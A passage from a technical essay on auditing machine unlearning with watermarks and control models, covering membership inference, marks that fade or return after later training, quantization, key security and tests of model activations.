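A provider that deletes the data completely can also fail the EVE test. Suppose the provider removes the photographer's original pictures and retrains from scratch. It never uses the altered copies, so the new model should still classify the targets correctly, and the test would show no evidence of unlearning. Wang and colleagues therefore say that EVE is suitable only for approximate unlearning.

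## Checking audits on models whose deletion history is known

Researchers can find limitations like EVE's before a dispute by testing an audit on models they trained themselves, since they know those models' training data. The audit should pass models retrained without the forget set and flag those still influenced by it.

### Positive and negative controls

A deletion audit can be checked by running the detector on two models whose history is known. The *positive control* learned from the forget set, and the *negative control* was retrained without it. If the detector finds no watermark in the positive control, it would probably find none in the provider's model either, whether or not the provider had deleted the data.

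One control of each kind isn't enough to estimate an error rate. An auditor who tests ten negative controls without a false positive can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-positive rate is below 26%. With 30 controls the limit is about 9.5%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. For a watermark test, the auditor can estimate the false-positive rate from random keys with little extra work, and so needs controls mainly to measure missed detections.

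In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 language models on data that presented a set of invented facts in varied formats and wordings, and 30 on similar data without those facts. They used the 60 models to check 12 measures of unlearning. ROUGE, a measure of text overlap, had an AUROC of 0.79. If each group's scores followed a bell curve and the two curves had the same spread, a ROUGE test with a 5% false-positive rate would catch only about 31% of the models that knew the facts.

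### A retrained model that fails the audit

Many researchers treat a membership inference AUC near 0.5 as evidence of forgetting, because the test no longer separates deleted records from records the model was never trained on. Gulati and Wunder checked whether retrained models meet this standard. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 research abstracts or book excerpts, then fine-tuned the same base models again on only 800 of those texts. The other 200 were the forget set. They scored each record by dividing the fine-tuned model's loss on it by the base model's loss, to adjust for some records being harder to predict than others.

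They decided in advance to accept the comparison only if the retrained models' average AUC lay between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Comparison after retraining | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Books | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| Books, matched comparison group | not tested | 0.523 |

An AUC of 0.122 is far from chance, because the score ranks deleted and comparison records in the same order in about 88% of pairs. An auditor who relied on this score would have accused a provider of keeping books it had completely deleted.

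The comparison group probably caused the problem. The deleted books came from a group that the base model had probably seen in pretraining, and the comparison books came from a group it probably hadn't. The AUC was about 0.46 before fine-tuning, so a check on the base model would have missed the problem, which appeared only after the models had trained on 800 other excerpts from the first group. When Gulati and Wunder compared the deleted books with unused ones from the same group, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this comparison after seeing the problem, and only for Qwen.

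Random keys avoid this kind of mismatch, but a retrained model is still a useful negative control for a mark test because it can reveal marked copies in the retain set.

Gulati and Wunder then tested three approximate unlearning methods on the abstracts with Llama, where the comparison had worked. These were gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, SCRUB, and a method called NPO that limits how hard the model is pushed away from the forget set. To pass, an unlearned model had to meet three conditions:

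- its AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55;
- its loss on the forget set had moved at least half as far as retraining would move it, while its loss on the retain set had moved by no more than a fifth of that distance;
- its perplexity on retained and unseen text had risen by no more than 10%.

Retraining passed in all three runs, but the approximate methods failed at every setting tested. In four of seven settings of the gradient method, the average AUC was close to chance, but perplexity on the retained text rose at least twelvefold, and about 50 million times in the worst case. These badly damaged models would have passed an audit based on membership inference alone. The result covers only the settings tried on one small model, so it doesn't show that the methods can never work.

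Two further controls measured how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. Repeating the original fine-tuning with new random numbers barely changed the average loss on the forget set. But a routine update on 200 new records moved that loss 13% of the way towards the retrained model's loss for abstracts, and 6% for books. If a watermark fades at a similar rate, an auditor shouldn't treat a slightly weaker reading as evidence of deletion.

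### When complete deletion makes no visible difference

A financial forecasting model can take only minutes to retrain, which makes a much larger set of controls affordable. Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, trained models to rank about 480 large US companies by how much their share prices would fluctuate over the next five days. The study covered 100 combinations of model design, training period and deleted year. For each one, Ye trained ten models with the year and ten without it, and measured how far apart the two groups were:

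d′ = (average loss without the year − average loss with it) / standard deviation

The losses are measured on the deleted year, and the standard deviation is pooled within the two groups. The statistic d′ is the distance between two distributions in standard deviations, like a√n/σ for a spread-spectrum mark. If both distributions are normal, a test of one model at α = 5% has a power of 26% when d′ is 1, 64% when it is 2 and 99% when it is 4.

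The measured values ranged from −0.4 to 14.0, and 17% were below 2. The turbulent year 2020 left the strongest trace in every model design, while calmer years often left almost none. Deleting a random sample as large as the 2020 data also made almost no difference, so the trace didn't come from the amount of data alone.

Every model in the second group had been retrained without the year, so deletion was complete in all 100 combinations. Where d′ was small, the audit still couldn't distinguish the two groups. Ye concludes that a negative result is inconclusive in such cases, because deletion may have succeeded, or it may have failed on data that the model had hardly memorised. A mark can help by adding a signal to otherwise unremarkable data, if the original model learned that signal.

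The retrained models also show how much predictive ability should remain after deletion. In one case, a model that had never trained on 2020 still predicted that year's ranking with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for the original. Pushing the original model's predictions for 2020 towards random noise moved it away from the retrained model's result and worsened its forecasts for a later year.

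A single day's share price can appear in the forecast target for one date and in the input for another, so a clean negative control has to exclude both kinds of example. Removing every example that used the deleted year as input or target took out about 25% more examples than removing only those with targets in that year. Similarly, a photographer's control model must not train on cropped copies or thumbnails of the marked pictures.

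Overlap between examples also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The same market affects all the companies on a given day, and examples from neighbouring days share most of their data. Treating every example as independent inflated the t-statistic by a median factor of 1.9. Correcting a t-statistic of 3 by that factor gives about 1.6, which raises the one-sided p-value from about 0.001 to 0.06. The auditor needs more independently trained models, because more examples from the same models can't remove the variation between training runs.

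### Asking which model is closer

Even a negative control can differ from another properly retrained model. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* showed this with small image classifiers, using ten pictures to be forgotten and 5,000 trained models for each procedure. A *two-sample test* checked whether each procedure produced the same distribution of models as standard retraining. Two of the procedures also retrained from scratch without the ten pictures, but one made half as many passes over the data and the other used larger batches.

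The paper then used a *three-sample test*, which also includes the original model. Its null hypothesis is

H₀: distance(unlearned, retrained) ≤ distance(unlearned, original)

This test therefore reports a failure only if the unlearned models are significantly closer to the original ones. The table shows how often each test reported a failure. The three-sample test and the two-sample figures for ε = 0 both use a standard distance called maximum mean discrepancy.

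| Procedure | Two-sample test, ε = 0 | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, half as many passes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining, larger batches | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Further training on the retain set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removing neurons that respond most to the forget set | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Weakening weights that matter most for the forget set | 100% | 10% | 100% |
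| Training on the forget set with random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With ε = 0.1, the two-sample test always flagged one of the two procedures that properly retrained the model but rarely flagged the removal of neurons. The three-sample test cleared both retraining procedures. Google Research's account of the work, *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), notes that the researchers used simplified versions of the unlearning methods. The table therefore shows how the tests behave and shouldn't be used to rank the methods.

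A model can pass the three-sample test while keeping much of the watermark. In the spread-spectrum example, the original model averages 0.5 and the retrained one 0. A model that keeps 40% of the mark averages 0.2, which is closer to the retrained model's average, so it would pass. Passing also means only that the test failed to reject the null hypothesis. To certify deletion, it is more useful to measure how much of the mark remains, on a scale from the retrained model to the original.

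Ribero also writes that a model can never perfectly forget data through changes to its current weights alone, unless it retraces its original training. This claim is broader than the result it is based on. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that result for models trained in several stages and for *local* unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set.

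The proof compares two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, which leaves them with slightly different weights. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the forget set. After t steps, the difference between their weights is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k)·XᵀX

Here Δ₀ is the initial difference, I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and X contains the k forget-set inputs. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set. For example, if a model has a single weight, its prediction for the one forgotten example equals that weight, and the correct answer is 0, then gradient ascent on the squared error with a step size of 0.05 multiplies the weight by 1.1 at each step. Two such models with initial weights of 1.0 and 1.1 are about 11.7 apart after 50 steps, so they can't both be close to the same retrained model.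 Retraining each model in its own original order wouldn't help in the long run, because the distance between the two retrained models would stay fixed while the distance between the two models undergoing gradient ascent keeps growing.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned language models with about 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets, changing only when the models saw the forget set. The effect of identical unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between some training orders. Forgetting was usually slowest when unlearning came right after the model learned the forget set. In a smaller experiment with six training orders, unlearning one wording of an answer also suppressed a second wording in two orders but left it intact in the other four.

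The proof doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training or come with a guarantee. It still gives auditors reason not to expect a locally unlearned model to match a retrained one exactly, and to put the controls through the same training stages, in the same order, as the provider's model.

### Choosing the forget set at random

Sarmasarkar and colleagues create a known deletion history by chance, because they choose at random which batches a model learns and then unlearns and which it never sees. The auditor's guesses about which were which gave these lower bounds on ε:

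| Unlearning method | Lower bound on ε, small photographs | Lower bound on ε, Shakespeare's plays |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based (uses the curvature of the loss) | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Model clipping (proven guarantee) | about 0 | not tested |

The Hessian-based method has a proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which these networks don't have. Its bound of 142.5 shows how an audit can reveal that a guarantee doesn't apply. For gradient ascent, the gap between 79.5 and 0.17 shows that a result on one dataset may be a poor predictor of the result on another.

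The zero for model clipping is harder to interpret. The lower bound on ε stayed near zero even when the researchers weakened the guarantee to ε = 100,000, which allows almost anything. With six batches and 100 runs, this audit could have reported at most about 3.2 by the paper's formula, even if every guess had been right. For two methods on simpler, convex problems with a proven ε of 5, the audits gave lower bounds of 0.29 and 1.45. The low values may reflect good deletion, a cautious proof or a weak audit.

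An owner could use the same design for a watermark test by giving each batch its own key. After unlearning, the keys of the deleted batches should score no higher than those of the batches left out of training. The coin tosses again provide a valid false-positive rate, and both groups of keys are tested on the same model.

### From controls to a dose-response curve

These studies suggest a set of control models for a mark test:

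| Control model | Expected reading | Possible explanation if the reading differs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the marked data | Strong mark | Weak mark, wrong key or faulty detector |
| Retrained without the marked data | No mark | Copies in the retain set or influence from an older model |
| Retrained with part of the marked data | Partial mark | Detector too insensitive to certify small residues |
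| Original training repeated with new random numbers | Strong mark | Large variation between training runs |
| Original model after a routine update | Strong mark | Ordinary training that weakens the mark |

To check a watermark test, the provider could retrain models on the retain set plus 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the marked data, several times each, and plot the test's readings against the percentage. Pharmacologists call this kind of plot a *dose-response curve*. WaterDrum's calibration test did something similar, but a certificate also requires the spread of the readings at each percentage, because the spread determines how often the auditor would wrongly clear a model.

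In the spread-spectrum example, an auditor can certify that less than half of the mark remains if T is below about 0.086. If the reading is proportional to the dose, this rule should clear about 80% of models retrained with none of the marked pictures, 35% of those retrained with a quarter and 5% of those retrained with half. Showing with 95% confidence that the last rate is below 5% takes at least 59 models retrained with half of the pictures, even if the rule clears none of them. Putting several owners' keys in each control model would reduce the number of models needed, but readings from the same model would share the variation of a single training run.

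Public models could supply part of such a curve. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides pairs of language models with one or eight billion weights, pretrained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was also trained on inserted texts, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on the larger dataset, and traces of texts that appeared only early in training could fade without any deletion. However, these texts carry no secret marks, and the number of copies measures how much a model was trained on a text rather than how much of that training was deleted.

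Retraining on part of the data also doesn't reproduce the side effects of approximate unlearning. To include them, a provider could keep a random tenth of the marked pictures in the retain set and unlearn the rest. The resulting model should still reflect the pictures that stayed. If other tests detect their influence but the mark has vanished, the method removes the mark faster than it removes what the model learned from the pictures, so a low watermark reading can't certify deletion.

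### Why not simply deploy the retrained model?

A provider that can afford to retrain for a deletion request can deploy the retrained model and skip approximate unlearning. Gulati and Wunder accept this, but reply that the provider needs retrained controls only to validate the audit. Suppose retraining costs $100,000 and approximate unlearning costs $1,000. Twenty controls and 500 unlearning runs would cost $2.5 million, while retraining for each of the 500 requests would cost $50 million. The saving disappears if the provider can collect requests and retrain once a month, which would cost $1.2 million a year.

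Researchers already share controls in this way. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures of unlearning on two groups of 30 models, following the design of Dorna and colleagues. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

But results from one set of controls may not apply to the next request. Ye tested 12 combinations of model design and approximate unlearning method, and only one stayed close to retraining in all four training periods. That combination closed 74% to 118% of the gap in loss between the original and retrained models, while the same method with another design closed only 44% to 79%. The audit's power also varied with the deleted year, so a strong result for 2020 would be weak evidence about a request to delete 2017.

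The reply is therefore convincing for a provider that handles many similar requests, with the same kind of mark, a similar share of marked data, and the same model design, training procedure and unlearning method. A change to any of these requires new controls. For the largest language models, even a few full retraining runs may be too expensive, and smaller models may not be reliable substitutes because larger ones memorise more. By contrast, each of Ye's models took between 3 and 18 minutes to retrain on a single processor, so a provider with such a model should just retrain it.

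## Where the robustness assumptions break

A copyright watermark is robust if it survives for as long as the content is worth copying. A pirate who has to ruin a film to erase its mark gains nothing by erasing it. A deletion audit needs a second property as well: the mark should fade only when the data's influence on the model fades. Copyright disputes gave engineers no reason to aim for this, and training doesn't guarantee it. In the novelist's case, there are four possible combinations:

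| | The stories still influence the model | The stories no longer influence the model |
|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the mark | The company ignored the request | The company retrained without the stories, but an unrelated page had copied the hidden string |
| Detector finds no mark | A new cleaning program strips out the string, and the next model trains on the stories without it | The company retrained and kept no copies |

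Watermark detection can wrongly suggest that a provider failed to unlearn data if its model learned the mark from copies in other sources. It can also miss a real failure if the model has lost the mark. Control models reveal a lost mark only if they go through the same changes as the provider's model.

### How marks fade when nobody deletes anything

Providers often keep training a model for reasons unrelated to any deletion request. *Leave No TRACE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how this further training affects a mark made by rewording text with Google's SynthID watermark. They fine-tuned a three-billion-weight language model on marked instructions, then trained it on 2.94 million unmarked examples. The p-value for detecting the mark rose from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶.

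The table converts this result to standard deviations. It adds the green-list mark of Sander and colleagues and the invented dish of Cui and colleagues, which also went through another round of training.

| Mark | Later training | Reading before | Reading after | Strength left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID rewording | 2.94 million unmarked examples | 20.6 | 12.5 | 61% |
| Green list | Human-written text | 7.9 | 5.6 | 71% |
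| Invented facts | Trivia questions | 5.4 | 4.6 | 85% |

All three marks were still easy to detect, so they were robust enough for a copyright dispute. The loss matters in a deletion audit, though, because if the auditor measures the mark before and after the later training, the provider will seem to have removed between 15% and 39% of it without deleting anything. If the provider also runs an unlearning method that leaves 60% of the mark, and later training leaves 61% of that, the final reading is about 37% of the original. The auditor may then certify that less than half the mark remains, even though unlearning alone left more than half.

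Later training also weakens the rest of what the model learned from the data, but not necessarily at the same rate. *LexiMark* tested a small model that had trained on books and then on company emails. The AUROC of a membership inference test fell from 97.0% to 86.7% when the books carried the mark, and to 72.6% when they didn't. The marked text stayed recognisable for longer than ordinary text, which is safer for a deletion audit. However, the test measures how familiar the whole text is to the model, so it doesn't isolate the mark.

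How long a mark lasts also depends on the kind of behavior that carries it. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) marks a model through the preferences of another language model that judges its answers during training. Some marks were conventions in how the answers looked, and others were strategies for solving problems. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the appearance marks, but a strategy mark was essentially unchanged after 1,024 steps. A hidden string is more like a convention than a strategy, so it may fade quickly.

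The amount of later training is also a poor guide to whether a watermark will survive. *SLIM* (2026) followed three marked sequences through further training on 200,000 other sequences. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, weakened the marks more than training all the weights did. Training on human preferences hardly affected them. The auditor can measure this weakening with a control model that gets the later training but no unlearning. *Radioactive Feedback* used a similar control, continuing the training of marked and unmarked models in parallel.

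A change of features can also weaken the reading. In the ImageNet experiments with radioactive data, marking 10% of the pictures gave a reading of about 12 standard deviations in a VGG-16 and more than 26 in a ResNet-18. Switching from a ResNet-18 to a VGG-16 and training on all the same pictures would make more than half of the mark seem to have gone. The test uses a linear map between the owner's features and the provider's, and a worse fit lowers the reading whether or not the provider deleted anything. The auditor should therefore check on unmarked pictures whether the map fits as well as before.

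A watermark reading near zero can have causes other than successful unlearning. These include an output filter in a black-box test and general damage to the model, as with KL minimization and task vectors in the WaterDrum experiments.

### Deleted content that comes back

A mark can also return after an audit. In *benign relearning*, an unlearned model recovers deleted content while training on harmless data that doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. The researchers made a Llama 2 model forget ten of these authors, then trained it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set had other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other had questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the deleted questions.

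After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set didn't restore the model's ability to name the authors, even though the questions contained their names. The second set, with similarly worded questions, restored it after a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names faster than the other methods, but the second set still brought them back completely. Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic, and they reduced this recovery by rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning. None of this text was watermarked, but marks with a fixed form, such as random strings, may be vulnerable to the same effect.

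A model can relearn removed knowledge with little training. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 training steps with eight texts each restored nearly all of a model's removed biology knowledge. For the older methods in the comparison, even general Wikipedia text was enough. The paper suggests that a provider could store the weight change made by unlearning and reapply it after each update.

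*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) explains the mechanism in a simpler kind of model. A *knowledge-graph embedding* stores a list of numbers for each person, place or thing, and uses the lists to score facts such as "Ann works at Acme". To forget this fact, an unlearning method changes Ann's numbers, which also makes the model worse at scoring "Ann lives in Oslo". When the provider next trains on Ann's address, the update moves her numbers back and so restores the forgotten fact about her job.

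A retrained model may also recover some deleted facts, because it can infer them from related ones. Fazel and colleagues therefore give the unlearned and retrained models the same update and subtract:

leakage = (U_after − U_before) − (R_after − R_before)

Here U and R measure how highly the unlearned and retrained models rank the deleted facts. One recent method had lowered the ranking of these facts almost to the retrained model's level. During the update, their ranking rose more in the unlearned model than in the retrained one, and the extra rise was about as large as the reduction from unlearning. The paper's own method accounts for the update during unlearning, and it leaked 46% to 82% less than the strongest earlier method, depending on the data and the model.

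*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that fine-tuning can teach a model about the forget set even if the model has never seen it. Comparison with a retrained model is therefore essential for telling whether knowledge that appears after fine-tuning survived unlearning or was newly learned. A random mark avoids this ambiguity, because if it returns during training on unmarked data, some trace of it must have survived.

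The measurement still has to be precise. In the spread-spectrum example, suppose T rises from 0.02 to 0.22 in the unlearned model and from 0 to 0.01 in the retrained one. The leakage is the difference between the two rises, 0.19, or 38% of the original mark. But if the four readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the leakage estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the mark's apparent return could easily be due to chance. Readings of the same model before and after a small update probably share some of their error, which would cancel when one is subtracted from the other and make the estimate more precise.

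Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, found an even faster return with a backdoor trigger much like Athena's. They assumed that the provider could identify only 10% of the pictures carrying the trigger. Retraining without those pictures left the trigger working 76% to 100% of the time, since the other 90% stayed in the training data. Changing a single layer cut that rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. The one-layer change therefore looks far better than retraining when judged by the trigger alone, even though the trigger came back after one to ten training steps. In one test, a single step on 128 pictures, eight of them with the trigger, brought it back, while the same step hardly affected a clean model.

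### When compression undoes unlearning

Providers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can reverse unlearning. Rounding gives all weights within an interval the same value, so if unlearning moves a weight only within its interval, the weight rounds to the same value as before.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that even a large unlearning update to Llama 3.1 8B changes each weight by about 10⁻⁶, while the intervals of a common 4-bit format are about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ wide. If the weights are spread evenly within the intervals, only about one in 840 rounds to a different value. For every gradient-based method tested, forgotten knowledge returned after the model was converted to 4-bit, with scores rising by 0.06 to 0.07.

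Some unlearning methods can limit the recovery of unlearned content when a model's weights are converted to lower precision. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed results. After 4-bit conversion, the score for word-for-word memorization of deleted books stayed at about 0.9, but the score for deleted news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8.

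Compression could also erase a faint watermark left by a short round of fine-tuning, because those weight changes may be small too. In either case, a test result from the full-precision model may not apply to the compressed one, so the auditor should test the version that customers use.

### Marks that make data easier to unlearn

A mark that fades along with the influence of the marked data may still be a poor guide to unmarked data. In *Invisible Watermarks, Visible Gains*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tested ordinary image watermarks, which barely changed the results of retraining, whether they were in the training images or only in the test images.

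They then designed WATER4MU, a watermark that makes pictures easier to unlearn. Two optimisation problems sit one inside the other. The inner one unlearns the marked forget set:

θ_u(ψ) = the weights θ that minimise −loss(marked forget set) + loss(marked retain set)

ψ stands for the settings of the network that adds the watermark. The outer problem adjusts ψ so that the resulting model does badly on the unmarked forget set and well on the unmarked retain set, while a decoder can still read the watermark.

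With 10% of CIFAR-10 as the forget set, the models made these errors on the original deleted pictures:

| Unlearning method | Ordinary pictures | WATER4MU pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| Further training on the retain set | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The mark reduced even the retrained model's accuracy on new pictures by 1.4 percentage points. When Sun and colleagues tested that model on marked copies of the deleted pictures, its error rose from 10.0% to 15.8%. An auditor who used only the marked copies would therefore overestimate how well the model had forgotten the originals.

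Unlearning altered data can also have the opposite of its intended effect. A 2026 survey of unlearning and "unlearnable" data, also titled *SoK*, reports an experiment on a language model fine-tuned on text with small changes meant to make it hard to learn from. Three unlearning methods then raised the model's accuracy on two of the three tasks it was supposed to forget.

An owner should be wary of marking software supplied by the provider. The owner can also mark a random subset of the pictures. If membership inference worked equally well on marked and unmarked pictures before deletion but works better on the unmarked ones afterwards, the marked pictures were easier to unlearn.

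### Robustness and security

All these problems can arise with an honest provider. Watermarking engineers call a mark's survival under ordinary processing *robustness* and its resistance to an informed opponent *security*. Venkatesan and Jakubowski's *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* states that spread-spectrum marks withstand ordinary image processing reasonably well but are less effective against informed opponents. The tests of radioactive data with different crops, network designs and distillation measured robustness. *Radioactive Feedback* measured both properties and found that ordinary training didn't erase its marks, but training aimed at removing them reduced the effect to as little as 1.8 percentage points.

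Security depends on the secrecy of the key, but the number of bits in the key can be misleading. A nearly correct password is useless, whereas a nearly correct watermark key may still find the mark. Bas and Furon (2012), in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, therefore define the *effective key length* as

ℓ = −log₂ P

where P is the probability that a random key works almost as well as the real one, for instance by finding the mark in 95% of marked files. For the double-cone detector, suppose every key within an angle θ of the real one, or of its opposite, works this well. In N dimensions,

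P = 1 − I_{cos²θ}(½, (N−1)/2)

This is the formula for false alarms, with the angle between two keys in place of the angle between a file and a key. If θ is 60° and N is 100, P is about one in 10 million, so the effective key length ℓ is about 23 bits, however long the stored key is. As a mark becomes very strong, marked files move towards the axis of the cone and ℓ falls towards −log₂ α, which is only about 20 bits at a false-positive rate α of one in a million.

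Security and robustness can improve together. Bas and Furon compared two ways of adding a mark, and the one that better withstood random noise also had the longer effective key. With moderate marks in 128 dimensions, the effective length could exceed 100 bits. But this assumes the opponent has no marked files. In their simulations, which gave the opponent at most 14 marked files, the effective length dropped dramatically after only a few.

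This is a serious problem for deletion audits, because the deletion request identifies the marked data. The photographer's 5,000 pictures were scattered among a million others until the request gave the company a list of them.

Repeated access to a detector can also reveal information about the key. Venkatesan and Jakubowski defend against this by randomising the detector. It secretly draws many random subsets of the coefficients, computes the correlation for each subset and reports the median. In their experiments, each of the 500 subsets contained 1.25% of the marked coefficients. If an opponent changes ten coefficients drastically, the probability that a given subset contains any of them is

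1 − 0.9875¹⁰ ≈ 12%

The median over all subsets hardly moves, though the average may change a lot. But with 64 altered coefficients, about 55% of the subsets contain at least one, so the median is no longer robust. This fits the finding that complete success required 64 to 128 correct guesses.

However, the median would be a poor choice for certifying deletion. If the mark survives in only ten of 1,000 classes, most small subsets of classes contain none of those ten, so the median does not reveal the mark. An auditor can keep the choice of test pictures secret and random without using the median, and should also check the classes with the highest readings.

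### Testing the model's internal representations

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a provider can satisfy output-based checks without changing the model's internal representations. Secret keys and random queries can't solve this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed from outputs alone can establish that a trained network has lost the data.

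Zhou and colleagues propose a test of the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network's layers compute. The auditor runs the original and the unlearned model in a controlled environment that reveals these numbers but not the weights, gradients or training logs. This requires more access than a black-box test but less than full white-box access.

For each picture, the test measures four changes between the two models:

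- which parts of the network respond most strongly;
- how far the list of activations has turned, measured as one minus the cosine;
- which reference pictures are its nearest neighbours;
- how well nearby reference pictures of the same class support it, compared with the support that other pictures have.

For example, suppose a picture's lists of ten nearest neighbours in the two models have five pictures in common. Together, the lists contain 15 different pictures, so the overlap is 5/15 and the score for change is 1 − 5/15 ≈ 0.67.

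Any further training changes activations, so the auditor needs *retained controls*, an equal number of pictures that the provider was allowed to keep. The decision then takes four steps:

1. For each of the four measures, subtract the average change in the retained pictures from the average change in the deleted ones.
2. Shuffle the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times, and recompute all four differences for each shuffle.
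3. Divide each difference by its standard deviation over the shuffles, after subtracting its average, and take the second largest of the four results.
4. Accept the unlearning claim if this number exceeds a threshold that only a fraction α of the shuffled results exceed.

Because the test uses the second largest result, at least two measures have to agree. The shuffles play the same role as control keys. If the provider did nothing specific to the deleted pictures, the labels are interchangeable, and the test wrongly accepts the claim with a probability of about α or less. In EVE, α also limits wrongful acceptance.

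Zhou and colleagues tested this on three image collections with retraining, SISA and four approximate methods. The test accepted 98.9% of the models that had unlearned a whole class and 94.9% of those that had unlearned individual pictures. It rejected more than 99% of the models designed to deceive output-based tests. On CIFAR-10, an audit took about four seconds. In one experiment, removing the retained controls lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for whole classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual pictures.

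These accuracies count a model as correctly accepted if someone ran an unlearning method on it, whether or not the method removed all of the data's influence. SCRUB passed 99% of the time for whole classes, although it left much of the deleted owner's mark in the WaterDrum language models. The researchers also retrained models without only part of the requested data, then audited the full request:

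| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole class | Accepted, individual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

A provider that kept a quarter of the pictures would usually pass. The test can give strong evidence against a provider that did nothing, but it isn't enough to certify unlearning.

The test also assumes that the controlled environment runs the submitted model and reports its activations faithfully, and that customers get the same model. The deleted and retained pictures must be exchangeable, meaning that they would respond the same way to an update unrelated to the request. If the request covers individual pictures, the auditor matches the retained pictures used as controls by class, but if it covers a whole class, the controls have to come from other classes, which may respond differently to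 any update. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that equal group sizes don't solve this. A photographer could make the groups exchangeable by choosing at random which pictures to include in the request, but would have to let the company keep the others.

A large change in the activations also doesn't show that the model has moved towards the retrained one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues address this by training several models without the forget set and testing every layer with a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to recover the deleted information from the activations. The unlearned model's score should fall within the range of the retrained models' scores, and a score far below it is suspicious too.

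*Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) found that new probes could recognise a deleted class from the features of a model retrained without it, so zero recognition is the wrong target for such a probe. A network that has never seen a labelled dog can still learn features from other animals that make dogs easy to recognise. Random marks avoid this problem in hidden layers as well as in outputs. But a test of the last layer's weights, like the one for radioactive data, may miss what remains in earlier layers.

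Giving the auditor both models also creates a privacy risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared simple classifiers before and after exact deletion. An attacker with both versions could identify the deleted records with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.98 across several datasets, but did no better than chance with only the new version. The auditor should therefore keep the earlier model confidential.

### Reserved keys and training records

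Owners can prepare for a later dispute by keeping some keys in reserve. A photographer might divide the pictures equally among five keys and disclose only one key in the first audit. The company would still know which pictures to delete, but not which ones share a key. Dividing the pictures weakens the signal for each key. If a mark's strength in the model is proportional to the number of pictures that carry it, a mark of five standard deviations becomes five marks of one standard deviation each. At α = 5%, the power of a test with one key falls from 99.96% to about 26%. Reserved keys therefore suit large collections, and they help only if the company can't remove all the marks without knowing the keys.

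Replayable training logs and cryptographic proofs provide evidence that doesn't depend on a watermark. Zhou and colleagues note that these methods tie the claim directly to the learning process, but they must be compatible with the training method and usually need planning.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this furthest, with models whose weights follow from exact formulas. Fixed features φ turn each picture into a list of numbers, and the data affect the classifier's weights only through two sums:

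G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ, with weights W = (G + λI)⁻¹B

Here y encodes the correct label and λ is a constant that limits the size of the weights. To delete a picture, the provider subtracts its terms from G and B and solves for W again. The full method also rechecks choices that the deletion could change, such as the value of λ. It matched retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests, apart from rounding errors. With hand-designed features, the model classified only 49% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. A ready-made feature extractor raised this to 98%, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the pictures used to train the extractor.

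## Many requests, repeated tests and the regulator's decision

Few providers can delete data exactly, so regulators will usually have to rely on statistical tests, and a national authority may need to run hundreds of them. The false-positive rate α is the chance that a single test wrongly accuses a provider that did delete the data. The share of accusations that are correct also depends on how many providers ignored their requests.

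### When most accusations are wrong

Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 deletion requests, each with its own key. The providers retrained without the data in 990 cases and did nothing in the other ten. Before the requests, every mark had a strength of 5 standard deviations, as in the spread-spectrum example.

| α | Ignored requests caught | Honest cases flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
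| 5% | 10.0 | 49.5 | 17% |
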